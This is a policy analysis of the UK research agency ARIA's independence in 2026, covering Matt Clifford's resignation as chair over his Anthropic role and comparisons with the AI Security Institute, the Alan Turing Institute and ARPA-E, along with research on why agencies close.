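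ARIA also relied on unwritten habits, such as civil servants' restraint when it draws its money during the year. An official new to ARIA could start asking it to justify every payment without intending to interfere. The science officials who knew ARIA probably moved to BIST with their work, which should limit the problem. ARIA has also worked with a business ministry before, since one drafted its Act and sponsored the agency until February 2023.

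The change may matter most in the next Spending Review, due in 2027. A Science Secretary could centre a Treasury bid on research, whereas Reynolds will have to weigh it against support for industry and trade. A business ministry also has less obvious reason to argue for AI safety research that has no market yet.

On 22 July, the day after the announcement, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee asked Reynolds about budgets as well as his new responsibilities, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026).

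ARIA kept working in the meantime, and took applications for its third group of programme directors until 28 September.

### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford had been close to government throughout his time at ARIA. He was Rishi Sunak's representative for the 2023 AI safety summit, and he helped create the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He then advised Starmer on AI and wrote the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500m fund for British AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

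At Anthropic he became managing director of international affairs, responsible for the company's dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to chair ARIA at the same time. McDonald (2026) later set out the government's account in a letter to Onwurah. With her own letter and press reports, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 July | Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
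| August | Officials assess the conflict of interest and agree safeguards that would let him stay as chair |
| 2 September | Clifford's new job becomes public |
| 4 September | Onwurah writes to Narayan, calling the two roles a "clear conflict of interest" |
| 6 September | Clifford decides to resign |
| 7 September | He announces his resignation; Onwurah says that important questions remain |
| 18 September | McDonald sends Onwurah the rules for the handover |
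| 6 November | End of the handover period |

BIST was ten days old when officials learned of the job. Its interim permanent secretary, the temporary head of its civil servants, agreed the August safeguards while Onwurah was still waiting to hear which teams the new department would contain. McDonald asked officials to consider stronger conflict-of-interest procedures at BIST "as a new Department", though he did not blame the reorganisation.

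The August safeguards required Clifford to withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and to keep what he learned at ARIA from helping the company. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also said the two roles would not conflict.

Onwurah disagreed because much of ARIA's research is about AI or uses it. In her letter, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by withdrawing from decisions. According to ARIA's accounts, the two research areas most closely concerned with AI safety and AI hardware cost £37.7m in 2025–26, or 29% of the agency's research spending, so a chair who avoided everything connected with them would have missed a large part of the job.

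ARIA also had a licence to use Anthropic's technology, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Anthropic said Clifford had not taken part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled those separately, with outside lawyers. Nobody has publicly accused Clifford of acting improperly.

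Clifford said he was leaving so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The timing favours the Guardian's account. Clifford had completed his first full term only in August and had just arranged to stay on, but he changed his mind two days after Onwurah's letter.

She had no power to remove him. Reynolds did, but his department had formally approved the arrangement and decided that he did not need to leave. Public pressure led him to resign within a weekend.

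### The rules for the handover

Reynolds asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For that period BIST agreed further rules with five main parts:

- Clifford should withdraw from discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA should take care over what it shared about the company or the sector.
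- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- He should not use his position to promote Anthropic or help it to raise money.
- He should raise a concern if Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties as chair.

The word "disproportionate" makes the first rule narrower than it looks. For example, if ARIA's programme on cheaper AI hardware succeeded, Anthropic would benefit greatly, but its rivals would gain too, so Clifford could arguably have taken part in discussing it. The August rule, as McDonald summarised it, covered any decision that might benefit Anthropic, whether or not other companies also benefited.

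The ban on partnerships went further than the rules on Clifford's own conduct because it restricted ARIA itself, which could not agree a partnership with one of the world's leading AI companies until its chair had left. The Act allows ministers to give ARIA orders only for national security, and McDonald did not cite a legal power for the ban. BIST could probably get ARIA to accept it because the department decided whether, and on what terms, Clifford could stay.

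ARIA also had to report to BIST every two weeks on any use of the safeguards, which would mean about four reports by 6 November. The framework agreement requires the Secretary of State to meet the chair only twice a year. Each time Clifford withdrew from a discussion, the department would learn that ARIA was considering something sensitive for Anthropic. Ministers could already demand such information, but with regular reports they don't need to know what to ask for.

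BIST had a good reason for these rules, and there is no sign that it used them to steer research. A minister with worse motives could still use the same method. If a chair depends on the department's approval, for whatever reason, the department can negotiate restrictions that it could not impose on the agency by order.

McDonald's letter was also one of the new government's first detailed statements about ARIA. Onwurah had asked how ministers would maintain confidence in the agency's independence, and McDonald described the procedures for managing Clifford's conflict of interest. He did not repeat DSIT's assurances about ARIA's freedom to choose research, though that may only reflect the subject of the letter.

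### Who controls the chair

ARIA's board could neither appoint nor dismiss Clifford. "Aria did not have a role in that decision," Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, told the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 8 September, in remarks reported by Times Higher Education. She agreed that the chair must not have a conflict of interest that impeded the agency. Clifford had announced his resignation the day before, and Fisher was answering in public for an arrangement that BIST had approved.

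In his letter, McDonald said BIST would begin arranging to appoint a successor during the handover. ARIA's website still listed Clifford as chair on 29 October, a week before he was due to leave. Neither the government nor ARIA appears to have named a permanent or acting chair by early December, so it is unclear who has led the board since 6 November.

A gap between chairs was likely. The UK government's *Non-Executive Directors, Advanced Research Invention Agency* (2024), an advertisement for two ordinary board members, allowed about two months from opening applications to finishing interviews, after which ministers would still have had to choose between the candidates. BIST would have had to advertise almost as soon as Clifford resigned to replace him by 6 November.

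The choice could affect ARIA well beyond the present Parliament. The advertised board posts had five-year terms. A chair who started such a term in early 2027 would still be in post when Fisher's first term ends in February 2031, and would decide whether to reappoint her.

### Independence from ministers and from companies

One reasonable argument for a chair like Clifford is that ARIA needs advice from people who know what AI companies will soon be able to do, as the cancellation of the original TA2 showed. Another is that a chair whom the prime minister trusts can explain ARIA's unusual freedoms to officials and defend those freedoms when money is short. Ministers strongly supported the agency during the years Clifford advised Sunak and Starmer, though this does not prove that he caused their support.

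ARIA would also struggle to find a good board without outside interests. The 2024 advertisement for ordinary board members offered £15,000 a year for six days' work, so most will have other jobs. One member, Max Jaderberg, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who advises ARIA but is not on its board, chairs Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

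Clifford's position was more serious than theirs because he chaired the agency and because Anthropic had hired him to deal with governments. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who move from government to technology companies take detailed policy knowledge with them, which can weaken the state when it later wants to be cautious about AI. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (openDemocracy, 2026) complained that British start-ups would have to compete with a lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion.

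Such influence would be a particular problem for AI safety research. Suppose a Safeguarded AI team found a serious flaw in software for containing AI agents, and fixing it would be expensive for the companies that sold the agents. An AI company with an executive on ARIA's board might hear about the result early or argue for a milder interpretation. Clifford could not have cancelled the project himself, but researchers who wanted to keep the agency's support might have hesitated to criticise the chair's employer.

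The ARIA Act offers little protection against this, since its main safeguards restrict ministers. The remedy in Clifford's case also depended on the government, because BIST assessed the conflict, wrote the rules and monitored compliance. If ministers policed ARIA's links with industry more strictly, the agency would be better protected from companies but would depend more on ministers. An independent ethics body with the power to block such appointments could reduce both risks, although ministers would probably want to choose its members too.

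### American partners and the regions

Onwurah had followed ARIA more closely than any other MP since 2021, but her committee lost its formal responsibility for the agency soon after Clifford's resignation. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that MPs would agree on 14 September to give a new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lead responsibility for BIST and its associated bodies. Onwurah's committee, now called the Science and Technology Committee, would officially cover only the Government Office for Science. The change followed from the closure of DSIT, and there is no evidence that it was a response to the Clifford affair.

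At the Lords committee's hearing on 8 September, Lord Drayson asked Fisher why most of ARIA's "activation partners", the investors and other organisations it pays to help turn research into companies, were based in the United States. He had raised a similar concern with Kendall in March.

Fisher said they were "world-class deep tech investors" who had to set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain. Drayson feared that they would become "acquisition partners", helping investors abroad to profit from ARIA's best intellectual property. Fisher did not think this was a large risk. She worried more about companies failing because nobody pays to turn their research into a product, and she thought a company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from.

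Her conditions only partly answer Drayson, who thought Britain's problem was commercialising research, not attracting investment for discoveries, and wanted to know whether ARIA should prefer British partners. An American partner could spend every pound in Britain and still help to sell the resulting company to an American buyer. Fisher's better argument is that a company that closes is worth nothing to Britain either. That argument does less to justify ARIA's choice if British investors would have supported the same companies with similar skill.

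ARIA continued to recruit partners, announcing five more on 22 September in *Building on what works and going further* (2026). It had probably chosen them before the hearing, so this is only weak evidence that Fisher resisted the pressure. Peers cannot make her change course, but Reynolds could by attaching a condition to ARIA's grant, though he is not known to have tried. As the minister for business, he has more reason than a science minister to care where companies end up.

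Fisher conceded more on the regional spread of ARIA's funding, which goes mainly to Oxford, Cambridge and London. She told peers that "we are not where we want to be" and that ARIA was adding new hiring processes to change this. A wider search for programme directors could bring in people who know researchers elsewhere, without forcing directors to fund weaker proposals to meet a quota.

ARIA's next programme directors start in May 2027. The first group took about nine months to get their main projects under way, and if the new group takes as long, its choices will not affect the regional figures until early 2028. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, may want faster progress. His ministers could attach a regional target to ARIA's grant, which would restrict programme directors' choices even if ministers did not choose any projects.

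## What happened to other research bodies under political pressure

No minister is known to have tried to overturn an ARIA research decision, so the agency's history is weak evidence of how it would cope with a government determined to do so. Politicians have put more pressure on three other bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of government; the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that depends on public grants; and ARPA-E, an American agency with its own statute.

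### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It is a team inside a ministry, with no Act of its own or separate legal existence, so ministers can change it by announcement.

DSIT renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported DSIT's explanation that the new name reflected a focus on serious AI risks with security implications. DSIT also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse. Critics already suspected ministers of losing interest in AI safety, partly because Britain and the United States had just refused to sign an international agreement on AI.

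The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different worry, about the renamed institute's planned work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took this as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier AI in defence, even though such systems have security flaws.

The renaming changed the institute's emphasis more clearly than it changed its research. The institute went on to lead the Alignment Project, so it was still working on whether AI systems do what their developers intend. But ministers could have ended that work too without anyone else's agreement.

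In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office as part of DSIT's abolition. According to the government's fact sheet, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce, with an adviser to the prime minister, would drive the overall strategy. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but its ministry is also responsible for promoting the technology the institute tests. The same conflict existed at DSIT, which also had both jobs.

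The institute's money comes out of its ministry's budget. The fact sheet did not include the amount that moved with the institute, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it gained or lost from the change. A minister could cut the institute's share without breaking a published promise like the one ARIA received in the 2025 Spending Review.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its trustees do not take orders from ministers, but the government allocated it £100m of core funding in 2024, which it would have struggled to replace.

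The Alan Turing Institute was already facing criticism when ministers intervened. A 2024 UKRI review found "a clear need" for its governance and leadership structure to change, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leadership team.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", although much of its research had been on subjects such as health and the environment. National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to ‘shift focus towards defence and security’* reported that he also suggested restructuring its leadership and made future funding conditional on the institute following his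 plans.

Staff took a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission that August. They warned that the institute might collapse, as the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported, and alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not concentrate on defence. Because the institute depends so heavily on one funder, such a threat would have much the same effect as the condition in Kyle's letter. The Commission began assessing the complaint, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

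On 15 August, about six weeks after the letter, Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed that the institute would do more defence and security work (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). They set up a working group of government officials and Turing staff and promised closer board-level links with the defence sector. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* noted that they meant to continue some work on health and the environment, at least where it suited the government or private and philanthropic funders.

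Innes announced her departure on 4 September, saying that the institute was starting a new chapter and that it was the right time for new leadership. The timing fits Kyle's suggestion of a change of leadership, but many of her staff had lost confidence in the leadership team well before he wrote.

Kyle had reasons to want changes. UnHerd (2025) argued that his letter followed extensive criticism of the institute for having little effect on British AI and failing to prepare the government for major advances. It also suggested that some staff were complaining because they had lost their projects. A minister who keeps funding an institute like that should ask it to improve, because the money is public.

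But the institute's weak performance does not show that a focus on defence was the right response. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told Times Higher Education that the new focus could exclude many researchers from the institute's work. He doubted that it would still count as the national institute for AI.

Ministers treated ARIA differently. In the month of Kyle's letter, his science minister defended ARIA's freedoms in the Lords, and according to Clifford, Kyle defended them too.

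The ARIA Act can explain only part of the difference. It limits the orders ministers can give, but Kyle does not seem to have had the power to give orders to the Turing's trustees either. He relied on the Turing's need for money, and ARIA needs its grant just as much. ARIA's better reputation probably explains more. It was new, ministers liked it, and its staff had not publicly revolted. ARIA could lose that goodwill after a few bad years, which should worry its supporters.

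### ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the American energy research agency modelled on DARPA, has faced more hostility than either British institute. Congress created it by statute in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate it or severely cut its funding, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*.

A US president cannot do this alone, because Congress can change the White House's budget request, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* explains. ARPA-E even expanded its activities during Trump's first term. In 2019 it launched SCALEUP, which gives successful projects more money to reach commercial scale, and it has repeated the scheme several times since (US Department of Energy, 2025).

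For the 2026 financial year, the White House proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by 57%, from $460m to $200m, instead of abolishing the agency. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which campaigns for energy research funding, asked Congress for $500m. Congress settled on about $350m (Almeida, 2026). It rejected more than half of the proposed cut, but ARPA-E still lost 24% of its budget in a year.

In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $300m for ARPA-E in 2027, a further 14% reduction (*Appropriations Update*), even though it recommended 1% more for the bill as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. No president has managed to close ARPA-E, but it would have about a third less money than in 2025 if the committee's figure became law.

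The cuts to ARPA-E came despite a strong record. In a review, the US National Academies counted more than 1,700 projects and at least 173 new companies, which had raised $15.2bn from private investors.

The administration has also changed how it presents ARPA-E's work. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the agency's programmes "actively support the administration's goal of restoring U.S. energy dominance". Officials may only be describing the same research in words the White House likes, much as ARIA stressed economic growth after Labour took office, or they may be choosing different projects. A budget document is poor evidence either way.

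ARIA could not count on Parliament to protect it in the same way. American voters elect Congress and the president separately, so an agency can lose the support of one and keep that of the other. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so ministers who wanted to cut ARIA's grant would also have the votes to approve the cut.

### How long agencies survive

Three cases are too few to show whether legal protection usually works, but political scientists have used survival analysis to study hundreds of agencies. This method estimates how long agencies last, including those that still exist when the data end. Its main measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an agency will close in a given year if it has survived until then.

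Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the old claim that government agencies are immortal. He found that 251 of 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%.

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how far each factor raises or lowers the hazard rate without assuming that the rate follows a particular pattern as agencies age. It gave these estimates:

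- An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party from the one in office when the agency began.
- It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when they were divided.
- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

The second result is bad news for a British agency, because one party usually controls both the government and the Commons.

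In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether agencies last longer if Congress designs them to resist the president. The article used similar data on 416 agencies to model how many years each would last. Agencies that did not have to go through the president's budget office in the normal way had close to a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, against 20% for the rest. Creation by statute added 20 to 30 percentage points to the chance of survival. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders raised it from about 25% to 35%, though this was the least certain of the results.

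ARIA has a statute and fixed terms for its chief executives, but nothing like the budget exemption. Few of the agencies had existed for 50 years, so Lewis's figures also depend heavily on the model.

The British results are less consistent. In *The politics of agency death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) used survival models to study executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies are units within ministries that deliver services, and ministers can usually close them without an Act of Parliament. James and colleagues found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and those that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to.

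Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British arm's-length bodies, excluding executive agencies, between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 closed. In their Cox model, bodies with substantial staff and duties of their own, the group that ARIA most resembles, had a hazard rate for closure 46% lower than advisory committees. Regulators had about half the hazard rate of bodies set up to represent groups such as consumers. ARIA is closer to the Arts Council, which ministers created to show that decisions were fair, than to a regulator. Bodies created for that purpose also seemed safer than representative bodies, but the evidence was weaker.

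Greasley and Hanretty expected governments to close bodies that their political opponents had created, but found almost no effect. O'Leary (2015) similarly found that political turnover made no significant difference to which bodies were listed for abolition or merger under the coalition government's 2010 plan to reduce the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed.

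These findings can be consistent with those of James and colleagues, because a new minister can easily close an executive agency, while closing a larger arm's-length body often takes legislation. The studies also measured political change differently. Greasley and Hanretty compared governments' positions on a left–right scale, which would barely change when a new minister from the same party took over. ARIA had that kind of change in July 2026. The study by James and colleagues is more relevant to it, but covers bodies that ministers can close much more easily than ARIA.

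### When an agency survives but changes

None of these studies would have recorded what happened to the Turing in 2025, because it did not close. ARPA-E would also count as a survivor, even after losing a quarter of its budget.

Closures can mislead too, because a government may close an agency but keep its work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board. That year, Republicans in Congress also targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. The Geological Survey survived and took in most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions. Lewis counts the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service as terminated, although their researchers fared very differently.

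Greasley and Hanretty suggest that new governments may leave old agencies alone because those agencies adapt to political demands just enough to protect themselves. If so, an agency's long life could be a sign of obedience as well as of independence.

In 2010, press reports suggested that Britain's new coalition government might abolish the Food Standards Agency. The agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against the interests of food retailers, and for checking that food was what the label claimed. A comparable change at ARIA would be for ministers to keep the agency but give AI safety research to another body, in which case Safeguarded AI might never get a successor.

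The studies also have trouble separating the effect of legal protection from the reasons for granting it. Politicians may write stronger laws for agencies that already have broad support, and that support may be why those agencies survive. Lewis tried to control for this using each agency's function and the political conditions when it began, but such controls are imperfect. His data also left out research institutions, so his findings may not apply to ARIA.

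Lewis's 2004 article cites another theory that may suit Britain better. The theory is that in countries where a new majority can easily change the law, politicians protect a policy by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the people who gain. ARIA's early spending commitments have delivered some benefits, but its funding is so concentrated that most MPs have little local reason to defend it.

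### The case for keeping research inside government

Independence can also leave researchers with nobody in power to listen to them. The AI Security Institute is much closer to government decisions than ARIA. On 13 October 2026 it gave evidence to MPs alongside senior officials, just after four leading AI companies had answered questions about how they work with it (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). A government institute can take a worrying test result straight to the people who write the rules, whereas ARIA's researchers would have to persuade a ministry that did not commission their work.

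However, the same hearing showed the limits of the institute's access. The institute had by then spent almost three years inside government, but the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act on AI risks.

The argument for access is strongest for work with an immediate use, such as testing a new AI model before millions of people rely on it. It is weaker for research that may take ten years, because the ministers who receive the results will not be the ones who funded it. Safeguarded AI's mathematicians can work without a minister's help, but someone has to persuade electricity companies and public bodies to use verified software, and a government department may be better at that than ARIA.

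Britain's agriculture ministry used to be responsible for both promoting the farming industry and keeping food safe. After a decade of food scares, starting with salmonella in eggs, Tony Blair's government set up the Food Standards Agency to restore public confidence. The Cabinet Office now has a similar double role in AI, although the AI Security Institute advises and tests but does not regulate.

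A second objection to insulation is that elected politicians should control how public money is spent. Lewis makes this argument about the United States, where each new insulated agency slightly reduces what voters can change by electing a president. As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways and said transport should be "no political football", but as president he complained that transport policy was incoherent and supported a single department to run it.

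John Redwood, a former Conservative cabinet minister, has made a similar case in Britain. He wants ministers to monitor and direct public bodies more closely. He blames the independent model for failures at the Post Office, the state-owned company that wrongly prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers, and argues that ministers could have intervened but did not.

The Post Office is a warning against treating distance from ministers as good in itself. ARIA is also harder to scrutinise than most public bodies because it is exempt from freedom of information law. But the evidence does not show that ministers use their control mainly to correct poor performance. James and colleagues found that agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and that replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Ministers may have dealt with poor performance in less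 drastic ways, such as replacing managers, which a study of closures would miss.

Closer ministerial control has also had drawbacks. In 2010, ministers took back the work of checking what was in food from the Food Standards Agency. When a scandal later broke over horse meat sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked it to the 2010 changes.

Parliament can scrutinise ARIA's spending, conflicts of interest and results without letting ministers choose its projects. That gives taxpayers some protection, but ARIA will still sometimes fund research that an elected minister would have rejected for good reasons.

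### ARIA beside the three other bodies

| Channel of influence | ARIA | AI Security Institute | Alan Turing Institute | ARPA-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Has its own Act; ministers cannot dissolve it by regulations before February 2032 | Has no Act; ministers renamed it in 2025 and moved it in 2026 | Is a charity with its own trustees, but has no statute that limits ministers' demands | Has its own statute; the president needs Congress to abolish it |
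| Money | Depends on a government grant with no legal minimum; ministers promised at least £1bn in 2025 | Depends on its ministry's budget | Received £100m of core funding in 2024; Kyle reportedly made future money conditional on his reforms | Depends on Congress, which cut its budget by 24% for 2026 after the White House asked for 57% |
| Appointments | Ministers choose the chair, who chooses later chief executives | Its leaders work for the government | Trustees choose the chief executive; Innes announced her departure two months after Kyle suggested leadership changes | The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice |
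| Public pressure | MPs' criticism helped to push out the chair; protests did not stop the climate research | Critics did not reverse the change of name | Staff complained to the regulator, but the institute still accepted the defence focus | Research groups lobbied Congress, which rejected more than half of the proposed cut |
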